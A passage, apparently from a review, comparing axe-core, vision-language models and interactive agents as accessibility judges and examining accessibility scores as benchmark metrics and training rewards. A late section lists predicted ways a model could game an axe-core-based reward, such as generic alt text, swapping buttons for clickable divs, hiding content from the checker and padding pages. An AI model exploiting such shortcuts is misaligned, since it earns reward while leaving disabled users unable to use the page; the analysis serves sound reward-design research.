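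Vision-language models can recognise that text is pale, but WCAG sets a minimum contrast ratio. A model that describes the helper text as having a contrast of "about 3:1" has not sampled any colours or applied the formula. A small error can change whether a grey close to the threshold, such as #767676, passes. Models have the same weakness when they repair pages. Zheng and colleagues describe models that tried to fix low contrast by changing both colours and ended up with dark text on a dark background. The second run of the checker caught the mistake because it measured the new contrast.

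Mehta and colleagues attribute the critic's three lowest scores to downscaled screenshots. The critic scored 36 per cent on whether main buttons are large enough and near their context, 54 per cent on overlong ungrouped lists, and 55 per cent on misleading emphasis on one option. Lost detail probably contributed, but it can't fully explain these scores, because the critic scored 94 per cent on uneven spacing at the same resolution and could have counted the items of a long list in the HTML.

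The third common error is a plausible finding without adequate evidence. A judge might report that a button has no visible focus indicator from one screenshot in which nothing has focus. Zhong and colleagues examined the causes of mistakes by GenA11y, AccessGuru and a third judge. The judges missed faults mostly because instructions were absent and evidence was missing or incomplete. They reported false ones mostly because the evidence was incomplete or the model misinterpreted the evidence or the rules. Faulty model output accounted for only a small portion.

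Their own system, InterA11y, therefore lets the model gather evidence while it judges. The model can call tools that calculate a contrast ratio, measure an element's position and size in the browser, look up a node in the accessibility tree or take a sharper picture of a small area. Other tools operate the page and record what happens. The system also has rubrics, which are instructions that break each criterion into specific questions and name the evidence needed for each question. In one example, the model checked whether a graphic relied on colour alone. It obtained a greyscale version, found that the categories could no longer be told apart and reported a failure.

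Zhong and colleagues started from GenA11y and added these parts in stages. The figures are averages over four models on the 682 test cases.

| Version | Recall (%) | Share of reports that were false (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GenA11y | 31.0 | 39.2 |
| With InterA11y's rubrics | 64.2 | 31.1 |
| With rubrics and fixed checks | 69.6 | 26.7 |
| With rubrics, fixed checks and tools on request | 76.4 | 9.4 |

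Better instructions increased recall the most, while the tools mainly prevented false reports. The increase in recall from 69.6 to 76.4 per cent could be due to chance, but the drop in false reports is too large to be. Errors caused by missing, incomplete or misread evidence fell from 121 to 35. The choice of model also mattered less in the full system, where recall differed by 8.2 percentage points between the best and worst model, compared with 24.4 with rubrics alone.

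These results may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers developed the rubrics and tools on the same test cases. The ten criteria also leave out text contrast, non-text contrast and target size, so the results don't show how much tools help with those. A measuring tool should help most directly there, because a program can compute the contrast ratio or the target's width exactly once it has the right colours or the right box.

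The model still has to choose what to measure and interpret the result. On the sign-up page, it could use tools to find that the helper text has a contrast ratio of 2.85:1 and that an icon button is 20 by 20 CSS pixels. Before reporting either as a fault, it must check that the text isn't exempt as part of a disabled control and that the button doesn't qualify for the spacing exception. If it asks for the contrast against the wrong background, the tool will return a precise but irrelevant ratio. In InterA11y, the tools removed 30 false reports that came from misinterpreting the rules, but they also led the model to miss 19 real faults.

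## Rule checker, vision-language model and interactive agent on the same pages

InterA11y's tools and instructions improved a model's verdicts, but mostly on small test pages, each built around a single requirement. Mishra and colleagues ran axe-core, non-interactive models and interactive agents on the same saved copies of real pages and scored them all against professional audits.

### Pages and reference labels

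The Library Accessibility Alliance, a group of library consortia, commissioned the audits, which cover online platforms that its members use. Mishra and colleagues turned the audits into 250 records from 24 pages on 11 scholarly platforms. Each record pairs a page with a WCAG criterion. The 78 positive records are those where the auditors reported that the page fails the criterion. The other 172 are negative only because the audit report lists no such failure.

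The absence of a reported failure is weak evidence of a pass. According to the Big Ten Academic Alliance's *Library E-Resource Accessibility Testing*, the consultants work for a set number of hours and are meant to identify some barriers, but not all. A judge that correctly reports a failure the consultants didn't get to is therefore scored as wrong.

The researchers sampled five negatives for each of 40 criteria, then lost 28 of them when they dropped a publisher whose website had changed since its audit. Criterion 4.1.2 (Name, Role, Value) has 17 positives and at most five negatives, so a program that reported a failure of it on every page would find all 17 and make at most five false reports. Of the 40 criteria, 25 have no positives, so the study doesn't measure how well any method detects failures of those.

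A judge gets credit for reporting the right criterion on the right page, even if its report is based on a different element from the one the auditors flagged.

### What each judge received

| Judge | Evidence | Task |
|---|---|---|
| axe-core | The saved page in a browser | Run the rules for WCAG 2.0 and 2.1, levels A and AA |
| Batch model, uncued | Screenshot and accessibility tree | Assess all A and AA criteria of WCAG 2.1 in three calls per page |
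| Batch model, cued | The same, plus counts of suspicious elements | The same |
| Per-criterion model | Screenshot, accessibility tree, the criterion's text and any count for it | Assess one record per call, with the option of "undetermined" |
| Agents | The saved page in a browser, with tools to inspect and operate it | Assess one criterion per agent |
| Coding agents | The saved page's source files | Audit the page, with or without a list of criteria |

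The counts given to the cued model come from simple rules. For alt text, a program counts the visible images with an empty name, though some of these may be decorative. No judge worked from screenshots alone, so the comparison does not show how well a judge could do with only a screenshot.

Each agent has a file of instructions for its criterion and a library of 31 tools. With these tools, the agent can query the DOM, read computed styles, measure contrast, take screenshots and press keys. It can also run axe-core, so the agents build on the rule-based checker. Compared with the batch model, they have more evidence, more detailed instructions and more reasoning steps. Mishra and colleagues changed all of these together and do not claim to separate their effects.

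### Precision and recall

| Judge | Positives found (of 78) | False reports (of 172 negatives) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| axe-core | 28 | 3 | 90 | 36 |
| Batch model, uncued | 52 | 33 | 61 | 67 |
| Batch model, cued | 58 | 33 | 64 | 74 |
| Per-criterion model | 46 | 28 | 62 | 59 |
| Agents | 67 | 53 | 56 | 86 |
| Claude Code, brief request | 47 | 26 | 64 | 60 |
| Claude Code, criteria listed | 60 | 49 | 55 | 77 |
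| Codex, brief request | 25 | 10 | 71 | 32 |
| Codex, criteria listed | 42 | 24 | 64 | 54 |

Axe-core is rarely wrong but misses nearly two thirds of the reported failures. The agents find most of them, but 53 of their 120 reports match nothing in the audits. Their precision is still well above the 31 per cent that flagging every record would give, but someone has to check their reports.

The cued model and the agents have nearly the same F1 score (0.69 and 0.68), so whether the agents are better depends on how much worse it is to miss a barrier than to investigate a false report. When the prompt listed the criteria, OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 17 more failures and Anthropic's Claude Code found 13 more.

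These precision figures would not apply to a typical audit, because the researchers deliberately included a high share of positives. The agents made false reports on 31 per cent of the negatives and axe-core on 2 per cent. If those rates held where only one record in ten was positive, precision would be about 24 per cent for the agents and 70 per cent for axe-core.

### The criteria that separate the judges

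| Criterion | Positives | axe-core | Batch model, uncued | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.1 Non-text Content | 8 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 1.3.1 Info and Relationships | 17 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2.1.1 Keyboard | 8 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2.1.2 No Keyboard Trap | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2.4.3 Focus Order | 7 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value | 17 | 16 | 17 | 17 |

Criteria 1.3.1 and 4.1.2 account for 34 of the 78 positives, of which the model and the agents both found 31. Axe-core found 24 of those 34 but only 4 of the other 44. Its overall recall of 36 per cent therefore comes mostly from two criteria that depend heavily on the page's code.

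The agents and the uncued model differed most clearly on keyboard operation (2.1.1 and 2.1.2), where the agents found nine of ten failures and the model found none. This difference would be very unlikely by chance if the records were independent, but pages on the same platform share code and may share faults. These ten records account for most of the agents' lead. Of the other 68 failures, the agents found 58 and the model 52.

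Mishra and colleagues ran the cued batch test with seven models, and none found either keyboard trap. But some found failures of 2.1.1, and Claude Sonnet 5 found four of the eight. A control that looks like a button but appears in the tree as plain text suggests a possible keyboard failure, and a model can detect that mismatch without pressing any keys.

The contrast results are too few to rank the judges. The model found only one more record than the agents, and the cued models found anywhere from none to all five. Axe-core found only one, which is surprising because it has a rule for exactly this requirement. The text it missed may have been over images, where axe-core returns "incomplete", or in a state that the saved page did not show.

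The uncued model found four of the seven focus-order failures without using a keyboard. An accessibility tree lists elements roughly in DOM order, which Tab follows by default, and a screenshot shows where they are on the page. If the tree puts a dialog's buttons after the footer, a model can infer that focus will probably jump. This method would miss the defect on the sign-up page, where tabindex attributes override a sensible DOM order, unless the tree included those attributes. Some of the four may also be lucky matches, since the model did not have to identify the jump that the auditors recorded.

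### Declining to answer

The per-criterion model answered "undetermined" on 92 records, 27 of which were failures. Among the 158 records it did decide, it found 46 of 51 failures, a recall of 90 per cent. Its recall over all 78 failures is 59 per cent, because the 27 undetermined ones count as missed.

The per-criterion model's 90 per cent is also a poor measure of its skill compared with the others. On the same 158 records, the cued batch model found 45 of the 51 failures, and the uncued model and the agents each found 42. The per-criterion model had mostly set aside the records that were hard to judge without interaction, including all seven on keyboard traps and 11 on keyboard operation.

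That makes the per-criterion model's abstentions useful. The agents found 67 failures, 42 of them among the decided records, so they must have found 25 of the 27 on which the model abstained. The uncued model found only ten of those. If an auditor had kept the per-criterion model's verdicts and sent only the 92 undecided records to the agents, the combination would have found 71 of the 78 failures. It would also have included any false reports the agents made on the 65 undecided records without failures. Mishra and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and a fair test would need new pages.

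However, a refusal does not prove that the evidence was insufficient. The model judged focus order in some cases and found three of the seven failures.

### How far precision depends on the labels

Mishra and colleagues marked 27 of the agents' 53 false reports as possible failures that the auditors had missed. If all 27 are real, the agents' precision would rise from 56 to 78 per cent, and their recall would be 90 per cent, with 94 of 105 failures found. Axe-core's recall would fall to at most 30 per cent, because only three of its reports were not in the audits.

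The 78 per cent figure is hypothetical. The researchers who built the agents reviewed the reports, screenshots and logs without opening the saved pages, and no independent auditor has checked the 27 candidates. All of the candidates come from the agents' reports, so accepting them adds only failures the agents had found. Mishra and colleagues keep the original labels for their main results.

Labels had a larger effect in a study by Oyelayo and colleagues, who ran axe-core and the language model Kimi K2.5 on 331 samples of HTML with violations and 331 corrected versions. Axe-core had a precision of 51 per cent and a recall of 93 per cent, and the model had 50 and 94 per cent. The study labelled the corrected versions as free of violations, although some may still have contained violations, and axe-core flagged about nine in ten of them. Axe-core's most frequent finding, content outside the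 page's landmark regions, is a best-practice issue and not a WCAG failure. Flagging every sample would have given an F1 of 0.67, slightly higher than that of either axe-core or the model. The similar scores are therefore very weak evidence about whether a model can replace axe-core.

Labels are more reliable when someone has confirmed the passes as well as the failures. Zhong and colleagues took elements at random from 54 saved pages. An accessibility expert and one of the researchers checked each element against a specific criterion, and a second expert settled disagreements. In the final labels, 107 elements failed and 90 passed. On this set, InterA11y had a precision of 93.1 per cent and a recall of 79.0 per cent, averaged over four models. None of the other language-model checkers had a recall above 44.4 per cent. Axe-core was slightly more precise than InterA11y, at 97.6 per cent. An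 agent can evidently find many more failures than a rule-based checker without half of its reports being wrong.

An interactive agent needs suitable tools to find accessibility failures. Zhong and colleagues gave the same instructions to two general-purpose web agents, AgentLab and Browser Use, which could already click, type and scroll. AgentLab found only 22.2 per cent of the failures and Browser Use 36.0 per cent, and nearly a quarter of their reports were false. With InterA11y's tools, they found 44.9 and 42.3 per cent and made fewer false reports.

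Even InterA11y found only 52.7 per cent of the keyboard and focus failures, far below the nine out of ten in Mishra and colleagues' keyboard records. Part of the gap is probably because an agent assessing a whole page needs to find only one failing control, whereas Zhong and colleagues scored each element separately.

### Costs, repeat runs and combined verdicts

The uncued batch model cost $6.38 for the whole set, and the per-criterion model cost $14.98. The agents' main run has no matching cost record, but a later run with the same model, GPT-5.5, cost $64.19 and found 66 failures. Agents using Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $36.65 and found 60 failures.

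The tenfold difference understates the cost of a complete audit. The batch model assessed every A and AA criterion on all 24 pages, at about 27 cents per page. The agents assessed only the 250 sampled records, at about 26 cents each, so running all 40 agents on a page would cost around $10. Each record took about 78 seconds to process, although the agents can work in parallel. These figures exclude the time a person spends checking the reports, which may well cost more than the model.

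A repeat of the GPT-5.5 run found 69 failures instead of 66 and gave the same verdict on 241 of the 250 records. Differences of two or three failures between agents are therefore no larger than the difference between these two runs of the same configuration.

The agents and the uncued model often found different failures. Accepting a report from either would have found 74 of the 78 failures, with 63 false reports and a precision of 54 per cent. Requiring both to agree would have found 45, with a precision of 66 per cent. These totals imply that the agents alone found 22 failures and the model alone found seven. Only about four in ten of the reports made by just one of them matched the audits, whether they came from the agents or the model. Agreement makes a report more credible, but discarding all other reports would lose most of the keyboard failures.

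### Saved pages, development and borrowed labels

Several features of the study could have favoured one judge over another. Mishra and colleagues recalculated the results without the records in question.

| Records included | Positives | axe-core | Batch model, uncued | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 250 | 78 | 90 / 36 | 61 / 67 | 56 / 86 |
| Without failures that need unavailable behaviour | 68 | 89 / 35 | 59 / 69 | 53 / 88 |
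| Without pages used in development | 15 | 100 / 40 | 62 / 67 | 58 / 93 |
| Without labels that came partly from axe | 67 | 86 / 28 | 57 / 64 | 53 / 88 |

*Precision / recall, in per cent*

Removing the ten positives that depend on behaviour missing from the saved copies hardly changes the results. Going by the rounded figures, though, the agents had "found" seven of those ten, and even axe-core had "found" four. Either the saved pages showed more than the researchers thought, or the judges were reporting other problems under the same criterion. If they were reporting other problems, the same could be true of the remaining records.

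Overfitting is harder to dismiss, because the researchers ran diagnostic tests on 19 of the 24 pages while improving the agents. On the other five, the agents found 14 of 15 failures, the model ten and axe-core six. The ranking stays the same, but the agents' instructions had already been revised by then, and lessons from one page can help on another of the same kind. Five pages are also too few to show how the agents would do on an unfamiliar site.

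Some of the auditors had used axe themselves, which gives axe-core an advantage on the failures it helped to find. Excluding the 11 records of such failures lowers axe-core's recall from 36 to 28 per cent, so this overlap cannot explain why the agents did better. The ranking also stays the same when any one platform is left out, with recall between 84 and 90 per cent for the agents, 64 and 70 for the model, and 33 and 37 for axe-core.

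### Generated pages

Recalculation cannot resolve the objection that people built these platforms and generated pages may fail in other ways. For example, Huq and colleagues found an average of about 80 violations per site on their generated websites, but these involved fewer than four different criteria. A judge that handles a few common faults well could do better on such sites than on the library platforms.

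Ge and colleagues compared their random keyboard explorer, which uses no language model, with axe, WAVE and an agent on their 31 generated websites. The agent attempts tasks through a screen reader while a model looks for failures in the log.

| Judge | Reports | Confirmed | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| axe | 18 | 17 | 94.4 |
| WAVE | 68 | 34 | 50.0 |
| Agent with a language model | 276 | 158 | 57.2 |
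| Keyboard explorer without a model | 309 | 274 | 88.7 |

The count for axe is low partly because Ge and colleagues ran axe and WAVE only on each site's first page and left out failures that don't concern blind and low-vision users. They also had no complete list of the failures on the sites, so the table has no recall figures.

It separates operating the page from interpreting it with a model, which Mishra and colleagues' agents combine. The explorer found more confirmed failures than the model-driven agent and was right more often. For rules such as "focus moves into a dialog when it opens", pressing the keys shows where focus goes, and a fixed test can then decide whether the page passes.

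The agent reached its step limit in 306 of 516 task runs, and even when it got through a page, the model could misread the log. In one case it reported that a ticket listing did not include the price, when the screen reader had not read that far. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes. The agent took 288 hours and cost $63 for the 31 sites, compared with 15.6 hours and no model costs for the explorer.

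The model was more useful for menus, date pickers and other composite widgets, which accounted for 160 of its 276 reports. Each kind of widget has its own keyboard conventions, so a small set of fixed rules covers them poorly. Fixed rules also can't decide whether a description is good enough for the user's task. For a generated page, a developer could run the explorer first, then use a model for the widgets and wording that the explorer's rules don't cover.

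## Accessibility as a benchmark score and a training reward

A benchmark or a training run usually needs a single accessibility score for each page, so its designer has to decide how much a pale caption should count compared with a button that the keyboard can't reach. Huq and colleagues made that choice for their 90 agent-built websites. They also asked three blind people to use some of the sites, so readers can compare the score with the problems those users had.

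### The 90 websites and what a screenshot could show

Three coding agents, running four language models, together produced 90 sites, 30 each of a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal with charts. Axe-core, IBM's checker and QualWeb audited snapshots taken while each site was in use. Eighty of the sites passed every functional test, but all 90 had accessibility violations.

| Success criterion | Sites that failed | What a single screenshot could show |
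|---|---|---|
| 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) | 90 | The pale text, though not an exact ratio |
| 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value | 58 | Nothing |
| 1.3.1 Info and Relationships | 37 | The visual structure, but not the structure in the code |
| 2.5.3 Label in Name | 36 | The visible label, but not the name |
| 3.1.1 Language of Page | 29 | The language of the text, but not the attribute |
| 2.1.1 Keyboard | 22 | Nothing |
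| 1.1.1 Non-text Content | 21 | The image, but not its text alternative |
| 2.5.8 Target Size (Minimum) | 13 | The small controls, if the scale is known |
| 2.4.1 Bypass Blocks | 11 | Nothing |
| 2.4.7 Focus Visible | 3 | Nothing without a second picture |
| 3.2.1 On Focus | 3 | Nothing without a second picture |
| 2.4.4 Link Purpose (In Context) | 1 | The vague link text, if it is visible |
| 3.3.2 Labels or Instructions | 1 | The missing label |

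If each criterion counts once per site, the table contains 325 failures, and screenshots could reveal at most 105 of them, or about a third. The share is much higher if every affected element counts, because 62.71 of the 80.43 elements with violations on an average site had poor contrast. A judge with only screenshots could therefore find nearly four fifths of the affected elements and still miss most of the failures counted by criterion.

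Keyboard failures add little to a count of failing elements, because the 22 affected sites averaged only 1.32 each. Most were scrollable areas in the catalogues that the keyboard could not reach. The true number is probably higher, since the checkers audited snapshots and pressed no keys. Results also depend on the task. The page-language failure affected 29 of the 30 catalogues and no other site, so something specific to that project probably caused it, perhaps the course documents embedded in its pages.

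### Testing the score against blind users

Huq and colleagues reduce each audit to a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (1 − (VP + CB) / 2)

Violation prevalence (VP) is the share of the site's elements that have a violation. Criterion breadth (CB) is the share of the checkers' criteria that the site violates. Including CB keeps one frequent fault from dominating the result. The 90 sites averaged 88.33.

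The published averages imply that the checkers cover about 40 criteria, so violating one more criterion lowers the score by only about 1.25 points. Suppose a site has 500 elements and a single fault, a submit button that the keyboard can't reach. VP is 0.2 per cent and CB is 2.5 per cent, so the site scores about 98.7 even though keyboard users can't submit the form. If they can submit it but 100 pieces of text are slightly too pale, VP rises to 20 per cent and the score drops to about 88.8.

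For the user tests, Huq and colleagues chose one site per project from the quarter with the highest scores.

| Site | Flagged elements | Criteria violated | Issues reported by each tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 6 | 4 | 4, 2, 3 |
| Meal planner | 15 | 2 | 10, 7, 5 |
| Travel journal | 25 | 2 | 2, 2, 3 |

The testers had by far the most trouble with the planner, although it had fewer flagged elements than the travel journal and violated fewer criteria than the catalogue. Its 15 flagged elements were also the fewest among the 30 planners.

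The testers and their tasks explain some of this. Poor contrast may account for many of the journal's 25 elements, but blind people don't encounter it, and a person with low vision might have ranked the sites differently. The planner also takes more work to use, because users have to fill in a long recipe form. Three testers and three sites are too few to show how well the score predicts problems in general, but neither of its two components ranked these sites correctly for these users.

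### What accessibility instructions changed

Coding agents can load files of instructions called Skills. Huq and colleagues took two popular ones from GitHub, a general guide to accessibility audits and a contrast guide that includes scripts for calculating contrast. They rebuilt 24 of the sites with each.

| Average over 24 sites | No instructions | General instructions | Contrast instructions |
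|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements with a contrast violation (%) | 12.53 | 4.60 | 3.98 |
| Functional correctness | 97.44 | 78.43 | 94.27 |

The general instructions raised the accessibility score by 4.07 points, but functional correctness fell by 19.01. They reduced contrast violations almost as much as the contrast instructions did, and the difference was not significant. Functional correctness fell much less with the contrast instructions. An agent may have fewer opportunities to break something else when its task is narrow and it has a script to run, but a comparison of two sets of instructions isn't enough to establish that.

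With the general instructions, the planners had both the largest gain in score, 7.18 points, and the largest loss in functional correctness, 30.56. On the planner that the blind testers tried, the issue counts went from 10, 7 and 5 to 9, 5 and 6. Across all three projects, the testers reported 38 issues without the instructions and 32 with them.

Huq and colleagues do not explain the loss of function. This loss may have raised the accessibility score, because the checkers have fewer page states to audit when a feature no longer opens.

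Scores also vary by chance. When the researchers repeated a configuration three times, the best and worst scores differed by 6.60 points on average, more than either set of instructions added. The improvement can still show up in an average over 24 pairs, but a developer who tries the instructions on one site can't tell from the score whether they helped.

Some repairs caused new failures. Agents given the general instructions added more descriptive aria-label attributes that left out the visible wording, which increased violations of 2.5.3. Agents without instructions made the same mistake, for instance on a catalogue button that showed the site's name and motto but had the accessible name "Go to course catalog".

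According to Huq and colleagues, this matches an earlier finding in *Human or LLM?* (Suh, Malek and colleagues, 2025) that models add more ARIA when a prompt asks for accessibility and make more ARIA errors as a result. Suh and colleagues had two models rewrite interface code from ten open-source websites, using summaries instead of the original code. The new code was often more accessible than the human version, especially in contrast and alt text, but the models handled ARIA poorly. The team's remedy, FeedA11y, runs a checker on the generated page and returns the violations to the model for another attempt.

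### Lighthouse scores inside larger averages

Many benchmarks for generated pages measure accessibility with Lighthouse and then combine that score with scores for other qualities. The Lighthouse score already leaves out how many elements fail an audit, and the combined score gives even less detail about accessibility.

*LongWebBench* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models screenshots of long web pages to reproduce in code. Its "code quality" score is the unweighted average of Lighthouse's four category scores: performance, accessibility, best practices and search engine optimisation. A page that scores 60 for accessibility and 100 in the other three categories gets 90.

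When the models received each page as a single image, GPT-4o had the highest code quality of the 13 models, at 95.59. But it scored 3.23 out of 10 for fidelity to the original and had the lowest score for page length, 1.92. Gemini 3 Pro had the best fidelity, 6.77, and a code quality of 93.00. A short page has fewer things that can fail an audit, which may explain GPT-4o's lead, although Zhao and colleagues don't report the four categories separately.

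*WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combined 24 measures using weights from a survey with 141 valid responses. The accessibility category received 9.9 per cent of the total weight, split between the Lighthouse accessibility score and measures of browser and phone compatibility. GPT-5-High scored lowest of the 14 systems in this category but came first overall, because its advantage in carrying out the requested functions more than made up the difference. GPT-4o came last overall but was above average on the Lighthouse accessibility measure.

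A survey can show what most customers value, but it is a poor way to weight a barrier that stops a minority from using the page at all, because most respondents will never encounter it. An average can also omit accessibility altogether. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (Sansford, Law and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge that averages two ratings of how well the page meets the request with ratings of its appearance and its code. The judge agreed with human preferences in 69.5 per cent of comparisons, but people were voting on overall quality, so this agreement is little evidence that a blind person could use a page the judge rates highly.

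### A11yn: a reward for fewer axe-core violations

A benchmark that ignores a barrier only misreports the page. A training reward that ignores it also gives the model no reason to avoid it. Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *A11yn*, trained a model of 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Coder, with a reward based entirely on axe-core. The checker rates each problem as minor, moderate, serious or critical, and the reward subtracts a penalty for every affected element:

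reward = 2.0 − (0.1 × minor + 0.2 × moderate + 0.3 × serious + 0.4 × critical)

A negative result counts as zero. Seven pieces of pale text, each a serious problem, are enough to bring the reward to zero, so an eighth does not lower it further. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are arbitrary.

For each of 6,800 requests, the model wrote six versions of a page. The training program loaded each version in a browser, ran axe-core and compared that version's reward with the average for the six. It then made the model more likely to write pages like those with above-average rewards. A second term in the training objective discouraged large changes from the model's original behaviour.

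Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 300 other requests, based on real web pages. Their main measure, the inaccessibility rate, gives each affected element 1 to 4 points for severity and divides the total by the number of elements on the pages. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Model | Severity points | Inaccessibility rate | Elements per page |
|---|---|---|---|
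| Qwen2.5-Coder before training | 5,392 | 0.38 | 47 |
| The same model with FeedA11y | 3,576 | 0.21 | 57 |
| A11yn | 1,918 | 0.15 | 43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8,588 | 0.27 | 106 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12,210 | 0.29 | 140 |

A11yn's training reduced the inaccessibility rate by 60 per cent. Its pages had slightly fewer elements afterwards, but the change was far too small to explain the improvement. GPT-4.1 rated the pages' appearance at 3.6 out of 5 both before and after training. Page size had more effect on FeedA11y's result. Its severity points fell by 34 per cent, and its rate fell further, by 45 per cent, because the pages had grown by about a fifth. Claude Sonnet 4 had more than twice the severity points of the untrained Qwen model but a lower rate, because its pages were three times as large.

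Nearly two thirds of A11yn's drop in affected elements came from two page-structure problems. The number of elements outside landmark regions, the labelled areas that let screen reader users jump around a page, fell from 894 to 143. The number of pages without a main landmark fell from 164 to 17. A model can fix both by putting the content inside a single main element, and axe-core classifies both as best practice issues, not WCAG failures. The number of low-contrast elements fell less, by 40 per cent, from 702 to 418.

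The landmarks help screen reader users, and contrast improved by WCAG's formula. But axe-core supplied both the reward and the test, so the results don't cover faults that it can't detect. Nobody checked whether the pages still worked. This gap matters because Huq and colleagues later found a loss of function with accessibility instructions.

### An accessibility factor that multiplies quality

*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes a model that writes a small interface for each request, such as a form for choosing a flight, so that an agent can finish the task with the user's answers. Its first reward came from a language model acting as judge. Some interfaces looked plausible and scored high but had controls that didn't work or submitted the wrong values. The researchers had another model compare the rewards with the outcomes of actual tasks and revise the scoring rules twice. The final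 reward for an interface that renders properly is:

reward = 0.20 + 0.80 × Q × A

Q is the judge's rating of quality, from 0 to 1. A is an accessibility factor that a program calculates from the source code:

A = 1 − 0.5 × min(1, P)

P = (0.110 × s₁ + 0.055 × s₂ + 0.056 × s₃) / 0.221

The three values of s are the share of labels that aren't plain text, the share that are too long, and the share of dropdown menus without a linked label. If three of nine labels aren't plain text and there are no other faults, P is about 0.17 and A about 0.92. With a quality of 0.80, the reward drops from 0.84 to 0.79.

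Multiplication makes the penalty for bad labels grow with the quality of the interface, so attractive design can't fully offset them. But A can't fall below 0.5, so an interface with perfect quality and the worst possible labels still gets 0.60, the same as one with half the quality and perfect labels.

The factor also covers very little of accessibility. The label check is useful, because a screen reader user may well not know what a dropdown is for if it has no linked label. The length check penalises any label of more than five words, such as "I agree to the terms of service", although WCAG sets no such limit. Contrast, target size, alt text and keyboard operation don't affect A. The three checks were developed to make interfaces work for a program that fills them in, and such a program can read low-contrast text.

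### How a page can satisfy a score without helping users

Researchers have observed some mismatches between scores and usefulness. The judge in *When Interfaces Speak* gave high scores to forms that failed in use. Agents in the study by Huq and colleagues added names that didn't match the visible labels. The illustration of A11yn's method contains a milder case. The improved code adds a main landmark and alt text, but one link still reads "Click this link!", which axe-core accepts because the text isn't empty. An arrow that leads to the next page has the alt text "Right arrow icon", so a screen reader user hears a description of the picture instead of the link's destination.

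None of these cases shows a model learning to exploit an accessibility checker. The ARIA errors came from instructions, and the link text was simply outside what the reward measured. The following shortcuts are predictions from how the scores work:

- **Generic alt text.** Calò and colleagues warned that a reward based on axe-core could encourage meaningless attributes. Under A11yn's reward, alt="image" earns as much as an accurate description. Yoon and colleagues report no check of what the new alt texts say.
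- **Worse elements.** A button without a name costs 0.4. If the model replaces it with a clickable div, axe-core's rule for button names no longer applies and the penalty disappears, but now the keyboard can't reach the control either.
- **Missing content.** A page with a title, a language, one heading inside a main landmark and nothing else could get the full 2.0 from A11yn. The small change in page size suggests that this did not happen on a large scale.
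- **Content the checker skips.** A form inside a closed dialog escapes axe-core until somebody opens the dialog. Text over a gradient can turn a contrast violation into an incomplete result.
- **Padding.** Extra wrapper elements lower any rate that divides violations by the number of elements.

Some rewards guard against empty pages. *WebUIProof* (2026) adds a small bonus for code with a richer structure and interactive behaviour. *When Interfaces Speak* gives only 0.15 to an interface whose accessibility snapshot, a text version of its roles and names, has fewer than 400 characters. Both may discourage nearly blank pages, but a model could satisfy them by adding unnecessary components or text. Checking the page against a list of what the user asked for is more direct, and Huq and colleagues used such lists for their functional tests.

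### A scoring design for the sign-up page

The sign-up page can earn A11yn's maximum reward even when some people cannot use it. If both icon buttons have names and axe-core runs with its default rules, which leave out target size, it reports five serious problems: the grey helper text and the four elements with positive tabindex values. A11yn's reward is then 2.0 − 5 × 0.3 = 0.5. If the model darkens the text and deletes the tabindex attributes, the reward rises to 2.0, the maximum. The "Create account" div still stops keyboard users from signing up, the icon buttons are still too small, and the alt text is still "image".

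A better design gives each kind of evidence its own stage, and a page earns credit from a stage only after passing the one before:

1. **Content and function, up to 0.2.** A program checks that the page has everything the developer asked for and completes the form with a mouse.
2. **Keyboard run, up to 0.4.** A program tries to sign up without a mouse. The three questions are whether every function works, whether focus can leave each control, and whether the order makes sense. The last may need a model.
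3. **Measured checks, up to 0.7.** Programs test contrast, target size, the presence of names and roles, and page language.
4. **Meaning, up to 1.0.** A model with the pictures, names and surrounding text judges whether the alt text serves its purpose, the control names are accurate, and the headings and labels fit.

A page that fails a stage gets partial credit for it, in proportion to the questions it passed. The original sign-up page passes one of the three keyboard questions, because focus is never trapped, so its score is 0.2 + 0.2 × 1/3, or 0.27. The boundaries between stages are as arbitrary as A11yn's weights, but they matter less than the order of the stages.

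The table compares this design with A11yn's reward and with an equally weighted average of the keyboard run, the measured checks, meaning, and a vision model's rating of appearance. The appearance rating is 0.9 in every row. Each row keeps the repairs from the rows above.

| Version of the page | A11yn's reward (of 2) | Equal average (of 1) | Staged score (of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
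| Darker text, no tabindex attributes | 2.0 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| A real "Create account" button | 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Larger icon buttons | 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Accurate alt text | 2.0 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The model's judgement comes last because models make more false reports than rule-based checkers do. If the model wrongly rejects a good description, the page loses only part of the final 0.3. A small critic like the one Mehta and colleagues trained would use little enough compute to run on every page, but it would first need training to judge alt text.

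A benchmark should list any checks that were not run as "not tested" next to the score. For the sign-up page, these include the error message for an email address already in use, which needs a server, and the layout with wider text spacing. The benchmark should also list an incomplete contrast result there, unless a second method, such as measuring the pixels, can resolve it.

Untested items need stricter treatment in training, because if the program leaves them out of the calculation, the model can raise its reward by making text impossible to measure. Counting untested items as zero removes that incentive, but a legitimate caption over a photograph then loses credit until a better test is available.

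The designers also need evidence from outside the score. A useful model is the audit in *When Interfaces Speak*, which looked for interfaces that scored at least 0.5 but failed the task, and for those that scored lower but succeeded. For an accessibility reward, a different checker and people who use assistive technology could judge a sample of pages. Their judgments should not be used in training, or the model may learn their blind spots too.

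### Gates compared with weighted averages

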